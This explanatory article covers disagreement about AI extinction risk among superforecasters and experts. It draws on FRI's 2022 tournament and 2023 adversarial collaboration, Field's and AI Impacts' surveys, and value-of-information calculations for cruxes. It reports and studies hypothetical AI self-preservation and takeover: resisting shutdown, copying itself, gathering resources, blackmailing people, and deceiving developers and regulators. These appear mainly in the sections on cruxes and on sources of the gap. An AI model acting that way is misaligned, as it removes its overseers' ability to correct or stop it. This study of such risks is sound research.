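# Disagreement about AI risk among forecasters and experts, and whose judgment each side trusts

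## Who was asked about AI risk, and how far apart were they?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by a given date. Some AI safety researchers put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at one in four or higher, while many experienced forecasters put it near one in a thousand. Nobody can check either figure yet, so anyone who wants to use these forecasts has to decide whose judgment to trust, and the forecasters have to decide the same about one another.

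Most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, FRI asked 169 people about dangers ranging from nuclear war to asteroid strikes. In a smaller study in 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why.

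### The 2022 tournament

Before the XPT, most published figures for existential risk were one person's estimate. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger gives the example of *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord listed his own probabilities in a table. Estimates were also hard to compare meaningfully because definitions varied so much that a "risk from AI" could be anything from annoyance to extinction. FRI spent about six months writing precise definitions and then asked everyone the same risk questions.

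The tournament's participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the write-up of its biological risk results by Bridget Williams and FRI. A companion post on AI by Rose Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the post must have swapped the two numbers by mistake.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, such as who will win a foreign election, what gold will cost, or whether protests will break out somewhere. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a government-funded forecasting contest, where it meant the top 2% of forecasters. Luck doesn't explain most of their success. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters'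 performance in one year and the next. The XPT's superforecasters either held the label from a 2015 study or had performed best in later contests by Good Judgment Inc.

The superforecasters' record covers short horizons, though. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which questions stayed open for 214 days on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters have so far been about as accurate as the experts on the XPT's short-run questions.

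FRI found the experts through advertising and through outreach to university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. They included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank generalists. Only about 30 of the 80 specialized in AI. Recruiting partly among people who study catastrophe probably makes a sample more worried. Williams concedes this for the biology experts, some of whom were recruited through a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common.

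The tournament ran from June through October 2022, in four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued the questions out together.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

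Every participant had to answer the main risk questions, for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. At each stage participants also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead participants to converge on good predictions.

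Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, with higher scores for closer predictions. This skill is usually called intersubjective accuracy. Good written rationales also won prizes. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about how others will answer, but it can't show when the whole crowd is wrong.

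Hadshar's table lists the resulting medians for AI. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
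| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. People sometimes cite these figures in place of the AI figures in the last column. Karger does so at one point in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, but elsewhere in it he explains that they cover all causes and gives 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters for AI alone.

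The AI experts rated extinction from AI as roughly eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and catastrophe as between five and six times as likely. This gap is only partly peculiar to AI. On nuclear war, the specialists put extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and the superforecasters at about 0.07%, a ratio of seven to one. In percentage points, the gap is much larger for AI, because both groups rated it the most likely of the named causes of extinction. On natural causes such as asteroids, the two groups gave virtually identical answers, around 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply inflating every small probability. Unlike AI, though, asteroid strikes have a long record from which anyone can work out a base rate.

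### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The two groups in the XPT hardly persuaded each other. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI designed its follow-up partly to test that idea. It kept the group small, dropped the other risks and asked each person for much more time.

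The format was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, often under a neutral umpire, and both then try to agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's view.

FRI picked 11 people from the XPT for the skeptical group. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their written reasoning and how they worked with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI or another catastrophic risk. Many in the group still called the danger serious, and one, under the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

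The 11 members of the concerned group were recruited differently. FRI wanted people who could argue the case clearly and whom it expected to put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, for instance at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these people also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the groups don't divide cleanly into "forecasters" and "experts".

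Open Philanthropy staff also recommended part of the skeptics' preparatory reading on AI risk, which included Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*. Most skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. The funder therefore helped choose the concerned participants and brief the skeptics. Any resulting bias should have helped the concerned side make its case.

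Everyone forecast whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the central question, which was called the "ultimate question" or U. The definition covers human extinction and any collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years without a break, with either world output under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or fewer than a million people alive. If AI killed a billion people in a single year and the rest of humanity rebuilt, that would be a catastrophe under the XPT's definition but not under the 2023 study's.

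Nobody will know the answer to U for decades, so the participants looked for cruxes. A crux is a question that resolves sooner, in this study usually by 2030, and whose answer would change someone's forecast of U. To measure that change, FRI asked for conditional forecasts, meaning the probability participants would give U if the nearer event happened. For example, the superforecasters who answered a survey at the end of the XPT had put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised it to 1% assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply across the board had arrived by 2070.

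FRI reserved "crux" for questions that would move a forecast a lot on average, taking into account how likely the event is. It used "red flag" for any event that would change someone's mind, however improbable, which people often call a crux in everyday argument. One candidate crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the skeptics' forecast of U from 0.1% to about 1%. But the skeptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

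The work ran through April and May 2023, mostly on an online forum and forecasting platform. Moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in the few times the tone turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

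Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into questions for "flash" forecasts, on which it recommended spending ten minutes. In total, 33 questions went through this stage. Four of the best became full questions that took about an hour each. For these, participants estimated the chance that the crux would come true and the chance of U if it did.

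The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The reading and the expert sessions may account for some of the difference, but the Forecasting Research Institute also reports in its summary that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and met deadlines more often. Even 31 hours is far more than people spend on an ordinary survey. Still, if either side could be accused of engaging too little, it was the concerned participants. Alexander had suspected the opposite about the XPT.

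Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of U from the start of the project:

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |

The medians started a factor of 250 apart, and two months of work barely changed that; they ended at 0.12% and 20%. The odd definition of U explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would allow for survivors and recovery, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

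Some members of the two groups were closer than the medians suggest. The most worried skeptic gave a forecast of 3%, and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 4%. The skeptics' own highest and lowest forecasts differed by a factor of thirty million, though probably no one can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk by reflection. Each group had 11 people, so each median is a single person's forecast, the sixth-highest in the group.

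The gap also doesn't measure how divided experts are in general, because FRI chose these people for disagreeing. It took only skeptics who put the risk below 1% and looked for concerned participants who put it above 10%, so someone at 5% would ordinarily have been in neither group. Both groups were more extreme than the AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% to extinction and 12% to a disaster far milder than an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group gave 25% to an existential catastrophe itself. The skeptics gave it 0.10%, which was below the 0.38% that the XPT's superforecasters had given to extinction alone.

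## On what do the two sides agree, and where do they part?

The two groups in FRI's 2023 study disagreed much less about AI as a whole than about existential catastrophe. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked both groups about a longer list of outcomes, some as far off as the year 3023. Rosenberg and colleagues report the medians below. The economic growth figure comes from a separate question.

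| Forecast | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
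| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| At least one severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one severe harm from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| At least one severe harm from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No severe harm in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Severe harm" means that AI causes human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

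Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The skeptics gave a 7.6% chance to a severe harm before 2100. They also gave twice the probability that the concerned group did to people misusing AI in a way that made life much worse.

Over a thousand years the groups look closer still. The skeptics' forecasts imply a 30% chance of at least one severe harm, and the concerned group's imply 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when forecasts cover longer periods and a wider set of harms. But the two groups worry about different harms. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06% by 2100, less than a hundredth of the 7.6% they gave to severe harm in general, so nearly all the harm they had in mind was harm that humanity survives. The concerned group's extinction medians add up to 15.5%, nearly half of the 35% they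 gave to severe harm.

These sums are rough, because medians don't have to add up. The skeptics' medians for the three periods come to almost 40%, not 30%. There is also little reason to trust anyone's forecast for the year 3023. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over long periods.

The groups disagreed much more clearly on timing. FRI asked when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The groups' median answers were 405 years apart, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants added that AI gaining this much power needn't be a bad outcome.

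The skeptics expect powerful AI by 2100 but think it would take another 350 years to take over. In follow-up calls with FRI, they gave several reasons. AI that can do 95% of cognitive work could still leave a "long tail" of important tasks to people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines may take longer to acquire physical skills than cognitive ones, and AI would need physical skills to gain power over physical resources. Developers might run out of useful training data. People might also build powerful AI and then hold it back, because it costs too much or because they agree to.

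The two groups' forecasts of economic growth didn't overlap. The highest probability any skeptic gave to growth above 15% was 11.2%, and the lowest any concerned participant gave was 15%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for existential risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting less risk. Some participants argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control very capable AI. Others argued that AI this useful would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

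### Four sources of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to four questions: how long it will take to build AI far better than humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether even advanced AI will still find it difficult to kill every human, and how well society will respond to the danger. They drew this list from participants' forecasts and written reasons, so it doesn't show how much each question contributes to the dispute.

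On timing, many skeptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs and major advances in robotics, and that people would be slow to adopt it even then. Members of the concerned group replied that developers could probably build such AI by combining or extending existing methods. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research. They thought robots wouldn't be necessary because an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do what it needed through computer systems.

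The skeptics didn't always expect less of machines than the concerned group did. FRI asked whether by 2030 an AI with suitable robotic equipment could assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions. Flint, a skeptic (the names are all aliases), put the chance at 75%, while Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 33%. Flint's forecast of existential catastrophe would have stayed at 1.1% whatever the answer. Flint evidently thought a robot that can build a model car is still far from a machine that can end humanity.

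Much of the argument about goals concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. If this is right, an AI could endanger people without hating them, because they might try to switch it off or might be using land and energy that it could use for its own goals. Members of the concerned group thought this could happen even with an AI with goals of limited scope. They also worried that a system trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a different one in unfamiliar conditions.

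The skeptics tended to accept that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no compelling reason to think this likely. They argued that getting rid of humans would help achieve only a small portion of possible goals, and that deception and violence have serious drawbacks. One skeptic expected AI trained on human data to develop human values. Another, Blake, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but no society has tried to exterminate them all.

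Blake's comparison is an argument against AI exterminating people deliberately, which accounted for most of the extinction risk the concerned group estimated (12%, compared with 3% for unintentional extinction). It is a weaker argument against unintentional extinction, because humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. Teshi, from the concerned group, expected people to lose control to AI, whose aims would then shape the planet much as human aims do now.

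FRI's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is about whether an AI could kill everyone. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and had started the project with a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's figures were 32% and 25%. Skeptics therefore rated an existential catastrophe a tenth as likely as mass death, while the concerned group rated it almost four-fifths as likely. The groups differ by a factor of 32 on whether AI will kill most people, and by a further factor of about eight on whether humanity would survive if it did. Multiplied together, these factors account for the 250-fold gap in the starting forecasts.

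This estimate is imperfect because the medians may come from different people and an existential catastrophe could unfold too slowly to count as mass death within five years. Still, it suggests that the groups mainly disagree about whether AI will do enormous harm at all. A smaller part of the gap concerns what would follow such harm. Riley, from the concerned group, argued that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about the rest and would have reasons to kill them too, such as taking their resources or removing a threat. Skeptics gave more weight to the possibility that humanity would recover from a collapse.

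Skeptics expected the dangers of AI to become apparent before they were critical, and expected people to respond by restricting AI or shutting it down. Blake thought the debate focused too much on technology and too little on politics and regulation. Arguing for the other side, Stella said that someone will eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal without limits, and that safe systems will help only if they can stop that system. On this view, a sensible response by most developers wouldn't be enough.

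### Different starting assumptions

Some of the disagreement is about more than AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies take a long time to spread, and little harm followed earlier alarms such as the one about the Y2K computer bug. Someone who starts from that assumption will want very strong evidence before believing that AI could kill everyone within a lifetime.

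The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. The spread of humans, for example, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. To this group, the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely alongside much smarter machines.

Neither comparison fits AI very well, because earlier technologies had no goals of their own and mammoths had no say in how humans were designed. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each group knew the weak points of its own approach. The concerned participants knew that many people had predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out not to matter much, and the skeptics knew that big changes sometimes come quickly.

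The two starting points also lead to different estimates of the risk. Many skeptics thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning, in which a long chain of things has to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose that each chain has five steps, and that each step has a 50% chance of happening. The risk of extinction is then about 3% if all five things have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, but about 97% if all five have to go right for it to survive.

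Both calculations treat the links as independent, which they probably aren't. An AI that can deceive its developers can probably deceive regulators too, so the skeptics' chain is more likely to happen in full than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. A society that handles one danger well is also more likely to handle the next, so survival is more likely than the concerned group's calculation implies. Allowing for this would bring the two answers closer together, but it wouldn't show which chain describes the world better.

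The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that anyone could learn much about the future from such arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues present all this as observation, because their project did not include a detailed study of worldviews. They don't know why people default to one way of reasoning or the other, but suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives.

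### Do larger groups of experts divide the same way?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI to look for patterns in their beliefs. This group was less extreme than FRI's participants, who were chosen for their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship program, which also funded the survey.

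Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, which Field based on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The responses formed two clusters of beliefs. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", AI systems won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and take control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

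These clusters resemble the two sides in FRI's study, but they are sets of beliefs that tend to go together and don't divide people cleanly into separate groups. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it, as FRI's skeptics did.

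Field's averages by profession also allow a partial check on FRI's four sources. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
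| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers differed sharply from the other respondents on how near AGI is, as the two sides did in FRI's study. They also differed sharply on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system, but much less on whether AI will develop drives of its own. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, so their averages could easily shift in a larger survey.

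Field also asked how well people knew certain technical terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract misstates this result, saying that only 21% "had heard of" the idea.) The better people knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The contrast was larger on whether people could always just turn AI off. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought so, compared with 41% of the rest.

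Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. But the influence could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into safety research, where they learn its vocabulary. Field's recruiting makes this hard to rule out. The safety researchers from the fellowship were unusually familiar with the terms and unusually worried, and a handful of such people can produce a weak correlation in a sample of 111. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

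If ignorance were the main cause, learning about the arguments should change people's minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but FRI's eight-week project, a much stronger one, also left the skeptics almost as doubtful as before. Ignorance can hardly explain their doubts, though it may explain some of the doubts of machine learning researchers who have never looked into the subject.

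#### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the fourth and newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people invited by mistake.

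AI Impacts asked published AI researchers to estimate the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, the mark FRI used when looking for concerned participants, and 26% gave at least 25%, the concerned group's starting median. The comparison is loose, because the AI Impacts question also covers people losing power without dying out, which would raise the answers. Even so, a substantial minority of published AI researchers seem to share the concerned group's view, and many others fall in the middle range that FRI left out.

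Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer to the same general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By the end of 2024 the median had doubled but the mean had risen by only two points, so a headline could suggest a dramatic rise in concern or hardly any, depending on which figure it used.

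The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that surpasses humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This is another reason not to treat optimists and people worried about catastrophe as separate camps.

In 2016 the researchers expected an even chance by 2061 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That date moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the newest one. But AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the newest answer to that question was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference, which may come partly from the definitions and how the questions were asked.

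FRI's skeptics similarly predicted powerful AI by 2100 but no loss of human dominance until 2450. Part of the disagreement over timing may therefore come from people interpreting the same question differently. Someone thinking of what machines could do in a laboratory will give an earlier date than someone thinking of what machines will have replaced in the economy.

Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In the newest survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if it developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred a slower pace and 29% the current one. Many more, 72%, supported more safety research. Over the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in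 which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though a researcher can worry more about other things day to day and still give extinction a 10% chance.

The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also almost two years old when they were published, and the field had changed a lot since they were collected.

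#### Newer and smaller surveys

More recent polls show a similarly wide spread, though they are too small to measure it well. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on whether AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knew enough to give a number. FRI's method could not include this last group, because it required every participant to produce a forecast.

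In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If people who publish on AI can't agree whether such a system already exists, two forecasts of its arrival may differ as much because the forecasters read the definition differently as because they expect different things to happen.

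Estimates also depend on the threshold for "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which helps explain why this result sounds far more alarming than anything FRI's concerned group said. It fits the pattern in FRI's long-run survey, where people's views were closer when the question was about serious harm in general rather than extinction.

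FRI also runs a panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is still no more than a useful assistant. A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary misreports the answers, so the percentages may be wrong. The averages also don't show whether most of the experts were unsure or whether confident experts disagreed with one another. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

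Only FRI's 2023 study clearly bears on trust between the two sides. FRI asked participants how their own forecasts would change if well-known alignment researchers, or superforecasters, changed theirs. Field didn't ask respondents whose judgment they trusted, and Portfolio's account of the AI Impacts survey mentions no such question. The Delphi experts said who should be most responsible for dealing with AI risks, naming developers and governments among others, but people can hold a company responsible without trusting its judgment.

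## How can a forecast show whose judgment a person trusts?

People can say they trust a group of experts without this affecting anything they believe. FRI's conditional forecasts test trust more exactly. If someone would change their own forecast on learning that a group had changed its mind, they evidently give that group's opinion some weight, and the size of the change gives some idea of how much.

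One possible crux in the 2023 study concerned alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. FRI named five (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) and asked whether at least three of them would say by 2030 that their probability of an AI existential catastrophe had halved. Each participant's view of this question comes down to three numbers:

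- P(U), the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100.
- P(C), the chance that the researchers change their minds in this way.
- P(U|C), the chance of a catastrophe if they do.

Riley, a member of the concerned group, answered 30%, 20% and 15%. If the researchers halved their forecasts, Riley would halve theirs too.

### Working out the missing answer

The researchers may also not change their minds, and Riley could learn something from that as well. FRI didn't ask participants for P(U|not C), their forecast in that case. It imputed the number from the other three, using the rule that a person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would hold in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

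> P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The case in which the researchers change their minds contributes 20% × 15%, or 3 percentage points, to Riley's 30% forecast. The other 27 points must come from the case in which they don't, which has an 80% chance. Dividing 27% by 0.8 gives 33.75%, so Riley should become slightly more worried if the researchers haven't changed their minds by 2030.

Riley expects a 20% chance of a 15-point fall and an 80% chance of a 3.75-point rise. These balance, because each change multiplied by its probability is 3 points. Anyone's forecasts must balance this way to be consistent, since a person who expected their forecast to fall on average would already have a reason to lower it.

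### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast of U. In an appendix to their report, Rosenberg and colleagues define it as the expected improvement in the person's log score. (The study has since appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025).)

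A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. In base-10 logarithms, Riley's forecast of 30% would score −0.523 if a catastrophe happened and −0.155 if it didn't. Since Riley thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 30%, the score they should expect is −0.265. Without the minus sign, this number is the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

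> H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest for someone at 50%. VOI is the entropy of the present forecast minus the entropy the person expects to be left with after learning whether C happened:

> VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Riley's figures are:

| Situation | Chance | Riley's forecast of U | Entropy |
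|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 30% | 0.2653 |
| The researchers change their minds | 20% | 15% | 0.1836 |
| The researchers don't change their minds | 80% | 33.75% | 0.2777 |

The expected entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.1836 + 0.8 × 0.2777 = 0.2589. Subtracting this from 0.2653 gives a VOI of 0.0064, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues publish. If the researchers don't change their minds, Riley becomes slightly less certain, because the forecast moves from 30% to 33.75%, which is closer to 50%. The VOI is still positive because the 20% chance of moving to a much more confident 15% outweighs this.

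Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the same formula to grade cruxes that language models propose for forecasting questions. They take logarithms to base 2, which would turn Riley's 0.0064 into about 0.021 without changing its meaning. They also show that VOI can be calculated by another route, through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new forecast p departs from an old forecast q:

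> D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For Riley, the divergence is 0.0265 if the forecast falls to 15% and 0.0014 if it rises to 33.75%. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.0064 again. Rosenberg and colleagues explain VOI this way.

The simplest alternative way to score a question is the average size of the change in percentage points, which for Riley is 6. Another compares how likely C would be in a world heading for catastrophe with how likely it would be otherwise. FRI rejected measures of this kind because they ignore how likely C is to happen at all. As Dai and colleagues point out, different measures can rank the same questions differently, so which question is "most informative" depends on the measure.

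Because VOI depends on the probability of C, it can be low even when a person trusts the group's judgment. Suppose Riley would still halve their forecast if the researchers halved theirs, but thought there was only a 2% chance of that happening. VOI would drop to about a twelfth of its previous value, although Riley would be giving the researchers' opinion as much weight as before. P(U|C) is the better guide to how much a person would defer to a group if it changed its mind, while VOI shows how much they expect to learn from the group by 2030.

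### Why low forecasts limit the expected change

Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can't coherently expect to become much more worried. If the median skeptic, at 0.1%, gave a 10% chance to an event that would raise their forecast to 1%, that possibility alone would account for the whole 0.1%. Their forecast if the event didn't happen would then have to be zero, and if they gave the event more than a 10% chance, it would have to be negative. By the same reasoning, they can give at most a 1% chance to an event that would raise their forecast to 10%.

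A forecaster can coherently give a large fall in their forecast a much higher probability than a large rise. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could give a chance of up to 77% to an event that would cut their forecast tenfold, to 2.5%. At 77%, they would have to be certain of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

One skeptic in the study started with a forecast of 0.000001% and considered how likely the events of the next seven years were to change it. The participant put the chance at perhaps 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. The participant then realized that the forecast must already be too low and proposed raising it tenfold.

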